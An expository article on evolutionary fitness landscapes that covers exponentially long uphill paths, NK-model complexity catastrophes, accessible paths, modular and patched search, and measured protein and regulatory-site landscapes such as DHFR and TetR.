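Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed a landscape where the climb to a peak is too long to finish. The landscape is a chain of groups, each with eight loci. Six loci in each group go through a cycle of changes, and the other two control when the cycle can continue. For a group to complete its changes, all the groups after it must make their full climb and then reverse it. A climb with m groups therefore takes twice as many steps as one with m − 1 groups, plus 10 more, which gives a total of 10(2^m − 1). From the starting genotype, exactly one mutation is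 helpful at each step, so every climbing rule follows the same path. With 480 loci, or 60 groups, the path has about 10^19 steps.

Each interaction in this landscape falls within 16 consecutive loci, so an NK landscape with adjacent partners and K = 15 can reproduce it. An algorithm that moves along the string could find the highest peak for 480 loci in about 31 million steps. Keeping K fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that a population can finish its climb on every landscape, although it does prevent the complexity catastrophe on typical random ones.

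Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that an uphill path of polynomial length always exists at pathwidth 2. They argue that exponentially long climbs already need three loci in the window at once, and that blocking every shortcut would require a fourth.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions?

The path lengths proven for specific landscapes and climbing rules would hold even if someone found fast algorithms for every problem in NP and PLS, but they apply only to those rules. The results for NK landscapes that cover every possible search method depend on the assumption that NP-complete or PLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Under that assumption, Kaznatcheev showed that even populations with recombination, frequent mutation and neutral drift cannot quickly find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2, because a computer can simulate these processes in polynomial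 time.

Researchers have also used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to estimate how long hard problems take. It holds that solving 3-SAT, a puzzle with three variables per clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but aren't necessarily false. An argument from the hypothesis that finding the highest NK peak takes exponential time would therefore need a new basis.

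The NP- and PLS-completeness of NK landscapes doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, and Fortnow notes that it doesn't speed up NP problems in general. For example, it doesn't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem. It also doesn't change how long the uphill paths are.

### Do such climbs occur in nature?

These results all concern the worst case, which requires carefully chosen fitness values. Walks on random NK landscapes were much shorter in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 loci, where the longest average walk was 49 steps. Finding the best genotype can also be easier on random landscapes. In 2002, Yong Gao and Joseph Culberson studied NK landscapes where each contribution is randomly 0 or 1, and asked whether any genotype scores 1 at every locus. They proved that in one random model, a polynomial-time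 algorithm answers this correctly for almost all large landscapes, and their evidence suggested that a second model was easy too. This is compatible with NP-completeness, which requires only that some landscapes are hard.

Kaznatcheev replies that nobody has shown that real landscapes resemble the random ones biologists simulate. He also questions the evidence from antibodies, which stop improving after six to eight changes. Researchers hadn't tested every further mutation, so the antibodies may not have been at a peak. Even if they were, evolution has shaped the immune system to improve antibodies quickly, so antibodies may be easier to improve than most other things that evolve. These are good reasons not to assume that real climbs are short, but they aren't evidence for exponentially long ones.

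A stronger objection is that an exponentially long climb needs either an enormous range of fitness or extremely small steps. Suppose the genotype at the peak reproduces e times as fast as the genotype at the start. If the climb takes 2.3 × 10^18 steps, the average step gives an advantage of about 4 × 10^−19. In a population of a million, selection can't act reliably on advantages much below one in a million, so it can drive at most about a million steps of this climb. The population would then drift, and theorems about uphill paths would no longer apply. It might still fail to reach the peak, but the reason would be that selection had become too weak to keep it climbing.

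However, even a climb that isn't exponentially long can outlast a species. With 1,000 loci and tree-shaped interactions, the limit is about 500,000 steps. Kaznatcheev cites an estimate by the biologist Richard Lenski that as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread through a laboratory population of *E. coli* in 20,000 generations. At that rate, 500,000 steps would take 100 million generations, and a real environment would probably change long before then.

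Lenski's bacteria were still improving after more than 50,000 generations in a constant environment. Kaznatcheev takes this as a sign that populations don't reach peaks quickly, and suggests that biologists think of organisms as always having room to improve. But he acknowledges that the bacteria may have been crossing small valleys from one peak to the next. They could also have been climbing a smooth hill with a few thousand loci left to improve, which would take far more than 100 steps even without the detours in these constructions.

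## Do added dimensions open ways past the peaks?

Every new locus gives a population more mutations to try, so added dimensions can also help it leave a peak. Fisher based his 1931 reply to Wright on this point, and later biologists built on it to argue that populations rarely get trapped.

### The way around a peak

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, describe Fisher's argument in terms of the conditions a peak must meet. A genotype is a peak only if fitness falls in every direction, so each new dimension adds a condition. Many genotypes that look like peaks in a few dimensions should therefore be saddles in many. A saddle is like a mountain pass, which is the highest point on the road that crosses it, although a walker who leaves the road can still climb.

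In the three-locus landscape, if the third locus can't mutate and has allele 0, then 110 is a peak with fitness 0.53, because its neighbours 100 and 010 are less fit. Once the third locus can mutate, a population at 110 can move to 111, which has fitness 0.77. The theoretical biologist Michael Conrad called this kind of escape an "extra-dimensional bypass" in 1990. But 000 is still a peak when all three loci can mutate, so adding a dimension doesn't free every trapped population.

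On an uncorrelated landscape, an added dimension opens a way past very few peaks. Suppose a new locus adds one neighbour to each existing genotype without changing that genotype's fitness. A peak among N loci then stops being a peak with probability 1/(N + 2), or about 1% when N is 100. The new locus also doubles the number of genotypes, so the total number of peaks rises by 98% with 100 initial loci. Pahujani and Krug conclude that Fisher and Wright were both right, because the chance that a given genotype is a peak falls toward zero as loci are added, while the number of peaks grows without limit.

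In the 1990s the evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets replaced the hills with "holey" landscapes, where genotypes are either viable or not and all viable ones are about equally fit. Østman and Adami note that biologists usually picture landscapes in one or two dimensions, where a few inviable genotypes can cut off a viable one, but that this is much harder with many loci. If a viable genotype has more than one viable neighbour on average, a large connected network of viable genotypes almost certainly exists. Maynard Smith had estimated this threshold for proteins, and *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* notes that mathematicians have since proved it. With 1,000 loci and two alleles at each, every genotype has 1,000 neighbours, so the threshold is one viable genotype in 1,000.

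A population can drift a long way along such a network, but the network need not lead to higher fitness. On the uncorrelated NK landscape with 1,000 loci, the network of viable genotypes breaks up when the minimum fitness for viability is raised to about 0.528, which only one genotype in 1,000 exceeds. Random adaptive walks on this landscape end at about 0.531, so drifting along the network would take a population no higher than climbing does.

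### When does an uphill path exist?

On uncorrelated landscapes, whether a path leads uphill depends only on how genotypes rank. Let a genotype's rank be the fraction of all genotypes that are less fit. Suppose two genotypes differ at d loci, and their ranks differ by β. A direct path changes each of these loci once, so there are d! direct paths, one for each order. The d − 1 genotypes along the way must all rank between the two ends, which has probability β^(d−1), and they must come in rising order, which has probability 1/(d − 1)!. The expected number of uphill direct paths is therefore

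d! × β^(d−1) / (d − 1)! = d β^(d−1)

With d = 100, this is 0.003 when β is 0.9 and 37 when β is 0.99. Hegarty and Martinsson (2012) proved in *On the existence of accessible paths in various models of fitness landscapes* that the change is abrupt. When d is large, an uphill direct path almost certainly exists if β is above 1 − (ln d)/d, and almost certainly doesn't if β is below it. For 100 loci the threshold is 0.954, so direct paths connect only the very worst genotypes to the very best.

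The average number of paths can be misleading. Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways*, showed that on average exactly one direct uphill path leads to the global peak from the genotype that differs from it at every locus, whatever the number of loci. Yet most large landscapes in their simulations had no such path, while a few had many because the starting genotype happened to be among the least fit.

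Detours make access much easier. Between opposite corners of a five-locus landscape there are 120 direct paths, but 18,651,552,840 paths that never visit a genotype twice, because a mutation can appear and later reverse. A longer path is less likely to be uphill, but on large landscapes the number of longer paths more than makes up for this. Along any path, a locus where the two ends differ must mutate an odd number of times, and every other locus an even number. Adding up β^k/k! over odd k gives sinh β, and over even k gives cosh β. The expected number of uphill paths therefore grows roughly as

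(sinh β)^d × (cosh β)^(N − d)

The threshold is the value of β at which this expression equals 1. *Accessibility Percolation on Cartesian Power Graphs* (Schmiegelt and Krug, 2019) extended the result to any number of alleles and any rule about which alleles can mutate into which. Paths that never repeat a genotype are very hard to count, so Schmiegelt and Krug counted all paths and gave a genotype a new random fitness each time a path returned to it. They proved that this doesn't change the chance that at least one uphill path exists.

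The table shows the thresholds for large N when any allele can mutate into any other. Two random genotypes differ at half their loci when there are two alleles per locus, at three-quarters when there are four, and at 95% when there are twenty. Since nearly all peaks rank close to 1, the share of genotypes with an uphill path to an average peak is 1 minus the threshold for random pairs.

| Alleles per locus | Threshold, every locus different | Threshold, random pair | Genotypes with a path to an average peak |
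|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 4 (as in DNA) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 20 (as in proteins) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 84% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that Oros and Krug (2026) obtained the figure for four alleles, 52.8%. Adaptive basins on random landscapes are therefore very large, and they overlap because a single genotype can have uphill paths to many peaks.

Restrictions on mutation can remove these paths. Suppose each locus has three ordered alleles, such as one, two or three copies of a gene, and each mutation moves one locus a single step along that order. On a large random landscape, there is then almost never an uphill path from the genotype with every locus at one end of the order to the genotype with every locus at the other end, however much fitter the second is.

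### Why do peak counts predict access poorly?

Smoother landscapes, with fewer peaks, do not always have more uphill paths. Hwang and colleagues found that if K stays fixed in the NK model, uphill paths between distant genotypes vanish as N grows. The cause is pairs of loci where 00 and 11 are both fitter than 01 and 10, whatever alleles the other loci have. To get from 00 to 11 at such a pair, a population must lose fitness at some step, and changing other loci first can't prevent this. With K fixed, each pair of interacting loci has a fixed chance of blocking uphill paths in this way, so a long genotype almost certainly contains some blocking pairs.

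The effect is easy to calculate if the loci form separate pairs that interact only with each other (K = 1). Each pair has four possible settings with random fitness values. A pair that starts at the setting opposite its best one is blocked if the starting setting is the second best, which has probability 1/3. With 100 loci, or 50 pairs, the chance of an uphill path from the genotype opposite the global peak is (2/3)^50, or about one in 640 million. From a random genotype, each pair has an 11/12 chance of having an uphill path to its best setting, so an average of (11/12)^50, or 1.3%, of genotypes have an uphill path to the global peak. On the uncorrelated landscape, the figure is about 28%, even though that landscape has about 10^28 peaks and the paired landscape has fewer than two million on average.

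Nevertheless, populations reach higher fitness on the landscape with blocking pairs. Its peaks have an average fitness of about 0.675, while walks on the uncorrelated landscape with 100 loci end at about 0.578. A population loses only part of a blocked pair's contribution, and the other pairs can still improve. Whether a population can reach the global peak is therefore a poor measure of how well it will adapt.

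A slight overall slope towards one genotype, by contrast, makes that genotype easier to reach. In the "rough Mount Fuji" model, a genotype's fitness is a random number minus a fixed penalty c for each locus at which it differs from a reference genotype. Hegarty and Martinsson proved that an uphill path from the opposite genotype to the reference becomes almost certain to exist as the number of loci, N, grows, even if c shrinks, as long as c × N grows without limit. A random landscape has one direct uphill path on average, and a small bias in favour of each step towards the reference creates many more.

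However, a slope this weak may not guide a population. In an earlier example, each locus had a small independent effect, and fitness also included a random contribution that depended on the whole genotype. The independent effect shrinks relative to the random variation as 1/√N, which is slow enough to meet Hegarty and Martinsson's condition if every locus has the same effect. An uphill path to the reference genotype would therefore almost certainly exist, but a random walk would still stop after a few steps.

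In another kind of landscape, a mutation always helps less, or harms more, when other mutations are already present. Such a landscape can have many peaks, all accessible both from the genotype with no mutations and from the genotype with all of them. Removing any one of a peak's mutations lowers fitness, so each of them helps when the others are present. Each must then help at least as much when only some of the others are present, so a genotype with any subset of the peak's mutations can reach it by adding the missing ones in any order. By similar reasoning, a genotype with all the peak's mutations and some extra ones can reach it by losing the extras in any order.

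Pahujani and Krug show that this pattern can arise when each mutation raises a trait, such as the amount of an enzyme, and too much is as bad as too little. With 100 loci, a peak with 50 mutations has an adaptive basin of at least 2 × 10^15 genotypes. That is a tiny share of the roughly 10^30 possible genotypes, though their simulations suggest that typical basins are much larger. Diminishing benefits are common in experiments, but biologists don't know how often the pattern holds throughout a landscape.

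### How can a peak be accessible but out of reach?

In 1987 Kauffman and Levin concluded that a population on an uncorrelated landscape can reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks from any one genotype. This seems to conflict with the large size of adaptive basins. If an average peak has uphill paths from 28% of genotypes, then an average genotype has uphill paths to 28% of the peaks, which is more than 10^27 peaks with 100 loci.

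The two results come from counting different paths. Kauffman and Levin considered a walk of typical length, in which the number of options starts at up to N and halves at each step. Multiplying the options gives roughly N^((log₂ N)/2) possible endings, or about four million with 100 loci. But most peaks differ from the starting genotype at about 50 loci, and a walk from a random start takes only about five steps.

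The uphill paths that reach distant peaks are much longer. The formula with sinh and cosh gives about 0.8N steps for a path near the threshold between two random genotypes. With 100 loci, a path to a peak 50 mutations away takes about 80 steps, and each step improves the population's rank by less than 1 percentage point on average. A random walk climbs much faster and runs out of fitter neighbours after a few steps.

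A peak with a large basin can still be a very unlikely endpoint for a walk. An average peak can be reached from 28% of genotypes, but each walk ends at only one of about 10^28 peaks, so an average peak is the endpoint of only one walk in 10^28. The long paths therefore don't prevent the complexity catastrophe.

### What if a population has more neighbours?

Many mutations don't change fitness, and these can give a population access to more improvements. For example, different RNA sequences can fold into the same shape. If single mutations connect a group of such sequences, biologists call the group a neutral network. A population can drift through the network and try the neighbours of every sequence in it.

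Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, calculated how this affects peaks when each shape has a random fitness. They defined a network's evolvability, ε, as the number of different shapes that a single mutation can produce from any sequence in the network. A network is a peak if its own shape is fitter than all of these, so the probability is

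1 / (ε + 1)

This is the formula for a single genotype on an uncorrelated landscape, with neighbouring shapes in place of neighbouring genotypes. A network with 500 neighbouring shapes has about a 0.2% chance of being a peak. If it is a peak, its fitness is the highest of 501 random draws, so it tends to be high. Larger networks usually have more neighbouring shapes, so the low peaks tend to be small networks that cover few sequences.

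Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) found in simulations of RNA and protein structure that such networks make the fittest shape accessible from most starting points, even when each shape's fitness is random. Srivastava, Louis and Martin added that networks with too few neighbouring shapes can't provide this access. They compared two models with equally large networks, and the model whose networks had fewer neighbouring shapes had more peaks in its landscape.

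If the spread of fitness values narrows as the system grows, as it does in the NK model, adding neighbours raises peaks only slowly. With 1,000 loci, fewer than one random genotype in 10^27 has a fitness above 0.60, so a neutral network would need about 10^27 neighbouring shapes for a typical peak to be that high. In that case, neutral networks could prevent the catastrophe only if the number of neighbouring shapes grew exponentially with the size of the system.

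Larger mutations also add neighbours. Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2022), in *Getting higher on rugged landscapes*, simulated inversions, which can move a population straight to a new hill. With ten loci on a ring, a genotype has ten neighbours by single-letter mutation and between 45 and 91 by inversion, and some of the inversion neighbours differ from it at several loci. On NK landscapes, populations with inversions reached higher fitness than those with single-letter mutations alone. But the number of inversions grows only as the square of the number of loci. On an uncorrelated landscape with 1,000 loci, a typical peak has a height of about 0.53, and even a million neighbours per genotype would raise that height by less than 0.02.

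### Which paths do populations take?

Added dimensions can create more uphill paths to the global peak, but also more paths to other peaks. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations of rough Mount Fuji landscapes in which extra alleles added both kinds of path. Paths to other peaks multiplied faster, so a smaller share of all uphill paths led to the global one.

Neutral networks can delay a population or lead it to a less fit outcome. In a model of 12-letter RNA sequences by Schaper and Louis (2014), a population could reach two fitter shapes, one much easier to produce by mutation than the other. The easier shape often took over because it appeared first, even when the rarer one was fitter. In a simulation of biomorphs, computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution, 68% of walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32% were still moving across neutral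 networks after a million steps.

The outcome also depends on which letters can pair in RNA. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (2026) compared the natural pairing rules with nine alternatives, using 200 random fitness landscapes for each set of rules and 1,000 walks per landscape. On average, more than 80% of walks reached the highest fitness under the natural rules and two of the alternatives. The average was between 70% and 80% under three other alternatives and lower under the remaining four.

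Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring a landscape by how far, on average, walks fall short of its global peak's fitness. They multiply each peak's fitness, as a fraction of the global peak's, by the chance that a walk ends there, add the results and subtract the total from 1. On most of the small landscapes they tested, neither the number of peaks nor the size of the global peak's adaptive basin predicted this shortfall well. Agarwala and Fisher also found that the features usually used to measure ruggedness have little effect on adaptive walks. In their models, the walks depended instead on how interactions between mutations change over long genetic distances.

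In measured landscapes too, a path to a high peak can exist that a population may not take. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) simulated 1,000 walks from each of 15,000 starting sequences on a measured landscape of DNA sites that bind the bacterial protein CRP. At least one walk reached a high peak from 28.6% of the starting sequences, but only 10% of all walks reached one.

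## Does dividing a large system into parts avoid the catastrophe?

When every component of a system depends on every other, giving a population more neighbours to search raises the peaks it reaches only slightly. Limiting how many others each component depends on works better, because in the NK model the height of typical peaks depends on this number, K, and not on the number of components, N. A system can grow without raising K if its components interact mostly within their own groups.

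### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, almost independently of the other rooms, while those across the whole building take days. Over this longer period, only the average temperature of each room matters to the others.

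Simon argued that systems divided into parts evolve faster because evolution can assemble them from stable pieces. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles all the parts in one go, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces if a phone call interrupts him. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The correct ratio is about 2,000. Simon counted five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, but most attempts succeed and therefore take ten.

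The story assumes that a finished unit is equally good in any watch. The NK model matches this assumption when the genotype is made of separate blocks of b loci that interact only within their own block, so that K = b − 1. Each block at a peak is the best of b + 1 random draws, however many blocks there are, so adding blocks does not change the average height of the peaks. The table gives the results for contributions that are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

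| Loci per block | Average peak | Best genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The average peak therefore has a fitness of 0.645 in a system of a million loci divided into blocks of ten, but only 0.53 in an undivided system of 1,000 loci. Small blocks lower the fitness of the best genotype, which is only 0.71 with blocks of two. But an average peak with blocks of two achieves about 80% of the possible gain over a random genotype, compared with half for blocks of ten and 9% for a single block of 1,000.

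Weak links between blocks can undo this. Suppose a share ε of each contribution depends on the whole genotype and the rest only on the block. A mutation then redraws b block terms and N whole-genotype terms, and the second group causes the larger random change in fitness once

ε / (1 − ε) > √(b/N)

With blocks of ten, that happens at ε = 9% for 1,000 loci and at 0.3% for a million. So if every part is linked to every other, the links must get weaker as the system grows, but they can stay as strong if each part is linked to only a few others, because a mutation then disturbs the same number of contributions however large the system is.

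Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, found this a little optimistic. He argued that connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

### Selfish patches

A search can impose boundaries on a system that has no natural blocks. In *Divide to Coordinate*, Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994) divided systems with many conflicting constraints into "patches". The search accepts any change within a patch that raises the total contribution of that patch's members, even if the fitness of the whole system falls. They found that this can lead to better results than judging every change by its effect on the whole.

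In *Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape* (2008), Campbell, Feeney and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 120 × 120 grid of elements with opposite edges joined. Each element's partners were its K nearest elements. They looked for low values instead of high ones, so the table shows 1 minus their results, which is the equivalent fitness. Each entry is an average over three landscapes.

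| Patch size | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 12 | K = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.591 | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.515 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.712 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.714 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.643 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.714 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.661 |
| Whole grid | 0.715 | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.656 |

The best patches beat the whole grid by 0.008 at K = 12 and by 0.005 at K = 24. At lower K they make no clear difference. Patches that are too small make the results much worse, and when each element optimizes only its own fitness, the system does barely better than random at high K.

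Some selfishness helps because a change that suits one patch also alters the contributions of elements just across its boundary. Total fitness may fall, which allows the system to leave a peak where an ordinary adaptive walk would stop. The neighbouring patches then face a different landscape and may find new improvements. Patch size controls the amount of disturbance. At K = 12, 36 of the 100 elements in a 10 × 10 patch have all their partners inside it, but in a 5 × 5 patch only one of the 25 does. Neighbours disrupt very small patches faster than those patches can recover, whereas with very large patches the system gets stuck on a poor peak. Kauffman and colleagues reported that the best division often lies near the transition between the two behaviours.

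Patches seem to work best as a temporary measure. Campbell and colleagues ran searches on 4 × 4 grids from all 65,536 genotypes and measured the average rise in fitness. It was 0.191 when changes were evaluated over the whole grid, but only 0.134 with 2 × 2 patches. Starting with 2 × 2 patches, then merging them into 2 × 4 patches and finally into the whole grid, gave 0.208. The pattern was the same on a network of 15 elements in three real modules. Even patches that matched the modules gave only 0.172 on their own, compared with 0.183 for the whole network and 0.190 for modules followed by the whole network. Campbell and colleagues caution that the benefits of division are small and not necessarily statistically significant.

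### Taking turns

In *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, Chanda and Yayavaram (2021) reported a much larger benefit at high K. Their algorithm, "incremental changes, taking turns", divides 20 loci at random into four or six units. It tries one random mutation at a time, accepts it if the total contribution of the mutated locus's unit rises, and records the fittest genotype it has visited. Over 10,000 landscapes, with 1,000 steps on each, the fitness it found fell by about 1% between K = 3 and K = 19, compared with about 8% for ordinary adaptive walks. The new algorithm outperformed adaptive walks only when K was above 5, because on smoother landscapes it soon ran out of acceptable mutations.

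Chanda and Yayavaram conclude that the complexity catastrophe is not inevitable, but their algorithm may succeed at high K largely because it tries more genotypes. Chanda (2020), in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, gives this explanation for an earlier version, which also did better with more units. With 20 loci and K = 19, the landscape is uncorrelated, so no search can be expected to beat the best of an equal number of random genotypes, however the loci are divided. An ordinary walk on this landscape stops at a fitness of about 0.64, while the best of 500 random genotypes averages about 0.69.

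Extra draws help much less in large systems. The algorithm therefore shows that a search can avoid most of the decline in a small system, but it doesn't show this for a large one.

Dividing a system into parts is also hard to apply to organisms. Both patches and turn-taking require a separate score for each part, whereas natural selection mostly acts on whole organisms. Turn-taking also needs a record of the best genotype so far, but a population has no record from which to restore a genotype it has lost.

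### What if the parts are species?

Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, had already studied separate parts that disturb one another, with species as the parts. If frogs evolve sticky tongues, for example, slippery feet become useful to flies. In the model, each trait's contribution to fitness depends on K other traits of the same species and on C traits of each species it interacts with. The species take turns trying a random mutation and keep it if it raises their own fitness. Sometimes they reach a point where no single mutation helps any of them; otherwise they keep changing.

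Roughly speaking, two species settle quickly if K is larger than C and take much longer otherwise. With more species, K has to exceed roughly C times the number of species. In simulations with 24 traits, K = 10 and C = 2, four species settled within 2,000 generations at fairly high fitness, but sixteen hadn't settled after 8,000. Average fitness among the sixteen stayed just above 0.5, and individual species sometimes fell below 0.4. Dividing a system into parts therefore helps little if every part interacts with all the others.

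Internal interactions lower a species' peaks when K is high, but they also give it more peaks, so it is more likely to be on one after its neighbours change. Kauffman and Johnsen placed 25 species on a grid where each interacted only with its immediate neighbours, with C = 1. Average fitness over 200 generations was highest when K was between 8 and 10. Species also did better than others in the grid if their own K was closer to that range, so Kauffman and Johnsen suggested that selection could adjust K. But the best value may depend on how long the simulation runs. No grid with K of 8 or less had settled by generation 200, and in the two-species simulations, low-K species were the fittest once they settled.

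### How could modules evolve?

Selection could also limit interactions as a genome grows. In Altenberg's model of selective genome growth, new genes arrive one at a time, and each affects a random set of fitness contributions. The genome keeps a new gene only if it raises fitness. As fitness rose, selection increasingly favoured genes that affected few contributions. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations above the fitness distribution of ordinary NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions.

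A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every contribution has the same value, and a new gene replaces some of them with random numbers. The gene stays in the genome if the average of the new numbers is higher than the old value.

| Current value | Gene affects 1 contribution | 2 contributions | 10 contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 8% | 0.03% |

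The filter has no effect at first, when a gene that affects ten contributions is as likely to survive as a gene that affects one. Genes added early may therefore stay highly connected, and later growth doesn't separate them.

Altenberg points out that if a genome's loci form independent blocks, recombination between blocks works on what is effectively a smooth landscape, although mutation still gets stuck on peaks within each block. If ten genotypes each have 100 blocks of ten loci, and every block is at a local peak, with peaks averaging 0.645, the fittest genotype will have a fitness of about 0.65. A genotype that combines the best version of each block would have a fitness of about 0.73. Recombination can assemble it one block at a time, with fitness rising at every exchange. A new block can also bring in several mutations that would each be harmful alone, so the population crosses a fitness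 valley in one step. In *Genome structure and the benefit of sex*, Watson, Weinreich and Wakeley (2011) conclude that under some conditions, sexual populations can systematically evolve fit genotypes that are essentially out of reach for asexual ones.

This works only if recombination keeps the modules intact. If each block's ten loci are adjacent on the chromosome, a single cut can split only one block. If they are scattered, the same cut splits most of the blocks, and a block that mixes two different peaks is usually no better than a random one. Recombination also requires variety in the population. Cooper and Kerr (2016), in *Evolution at ‘Sutures’ and ‘Centers’*, note that populations spread over a large area may hold more variety, but individuals there tend to mate with similar neighbours. In the simulations in *Recombination and peak jumping*, recombination between genotypes on different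 peaks could produce a new, higher peak, and rates as low as 10^−7 were enough on many landscapes. In some cases recombination helped only if it was rare, because frequent recombination can break up a new combination before it spreads.

### Departments in firms

Organisation theorists have applied these models to companies, where managers can choose the boundaries. In 1997 Daniel Levinthal modelled a firm as a string of policy choices and found that firms with tightly linked choices had more trouble adapting when their environment changed. In 1999 Bill McKelvey used Kauffman's model of coupled species to argue that competing firms should keep their interdependence moderate to avoid a complexity catastrophe. Both conclusions came from models, so they depend on whether a firm's choices interact as the NK model assumes.

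The choice of boundaries can also prevent a firm from finding the best solution. Marengo and Dosi showed in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* that decentralised search is very unlikely to produce the optimal solution if the elements of a problem are highly interdependent. Suppose a new product and a new factory would be profitable together, but either one alone would lose money. If separate departments control the two decisions and each considers only its own change, each will reject it. Competition between firms won't help if they all have the same departments, because none of them will try the combination.

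A single department that controls both decisions could try them together. But managers often don't know in advance which decisions interact, and each yes-or-no decision they add doubles the number of combinations the department has to consider. Ten decisions give 1,024 combinations, and 50 give about 10^15.

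## What do measurements of real systems show?

Biologists need measurements, not just models, to learn how rugged real landscapes are, but for decades they had hardly any. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues published an influential set in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*. They studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together, the mutations raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The team measured the resistance of all 32 combinations and found that only 18 of the 120 direct paths to the enzyme with all five raise resistance at every step.

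Weinreich and colleagues concluded that evolution can follow few routes, but 18 uphill paths is more than expected on an uncorrelated landscape. On such a landscape, only about 5 of the 120 paths would be uphill on average, even if the starting enzyme were the worst of the 32 and the final one the best. The choice of mutations may have raised the number, because biologists already knew that these five work well together.

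Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, also considered indirect paths. They varied four amino acids in GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, and measured about 149,000 of the 160,000 possible versions. Reciprocal sign epistasis blocked many direct paths to better versions, but populations could often get around these blocks by gaining an extra mutation and losing it later.

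### An enzyme with 514 peaks

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured fitness in living bacteria. They edited nine letters of the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Changing these letters can produce 262,144 versions of the gene. They grew the bacteria together in the drug, counted each version before and after, and obtained a fitness value for 99.7% of the possible versions.

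About 93% of the versions made an enzyme that didn't work. Papkou and colleagues analysed the working versions and their non-working neighbours, a connected region of 135,178 genotypes. The region had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the natural enzyme. The researchers classed 74 as high peaks, where resistance to trimethoprim was at least 100 times the natural level.

Of a million simulated adaptive walks from random starting points, 76.5% ended at a high peak. Successful walks took 5.6 steps on average. In simulations where several mutants could compete at once, 73.1% of populations reached a high peak, most of them within 10,000 generations.

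The high peaks are easy to reach because they share one broad hill. All 74 of them, and nearly all working enzymes, have one of two similar amino acids at a particular position. Once a walk acquires either one, it has many uphill routes. The median high peak can be reached by uphill steps from 93,597 genotypes (its adaptive basin), or 69% of the region, while the median low peak can be reached from only 28. Detours mattered little, unlike in GB1.

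Most walks therefore ended at a fitness far above the average. A typical genotype in this region has a broken enzyme, and the high peaks are at least about four times as fit.

### Switches for bacterial genes

Populations did less well on landscapes of the short DNA sites where proteins attach to control genes. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, varied eight letters of the site where the protein TetR attaches to switch off a nearby gene. That gene made the bacteria glow, so dimmer cells had stronger sites. In 2026 they published results for CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that each control many *E. coli* genes. In these four landscapes, a high peak is a site that works better than the natural one.

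| Landscape | Letters varied | Genotypes measured | Peaks | High peaks | Walks that reached a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 9 | 261,382 (99.7%) | 514 | 74 (14%) | 76.5% |
| TetR | 8 | 17,765 (27%) | 2,092 | 58 (2.8%) | 20% |
| CRP | 8 | 31,975 (49%) | 2,154 | 61 (2.8%) | 10% |
| Fis | 8 | 43,222 (66%) | 2,312 | 172 (7.4%) | 15% |
| IHF | 8 | 41,325 (63%) | 2,453 | 199 (8.1%) | 13% |

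The success rates in the last column are hard to compare because the natural sites used as the standard are so strong. The sites for CRP, Fis and IHF are all more than three standard deviations stronger than the average sequence. On an uncorrelated landscape with 24 neighbours per genotype and normally distributed fitness, a typical peak is about two standard deviations above the average. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, walks on the measured landscapes reached high peaks almost three times as often as walks on landscapes with the same values randomly shuffled.

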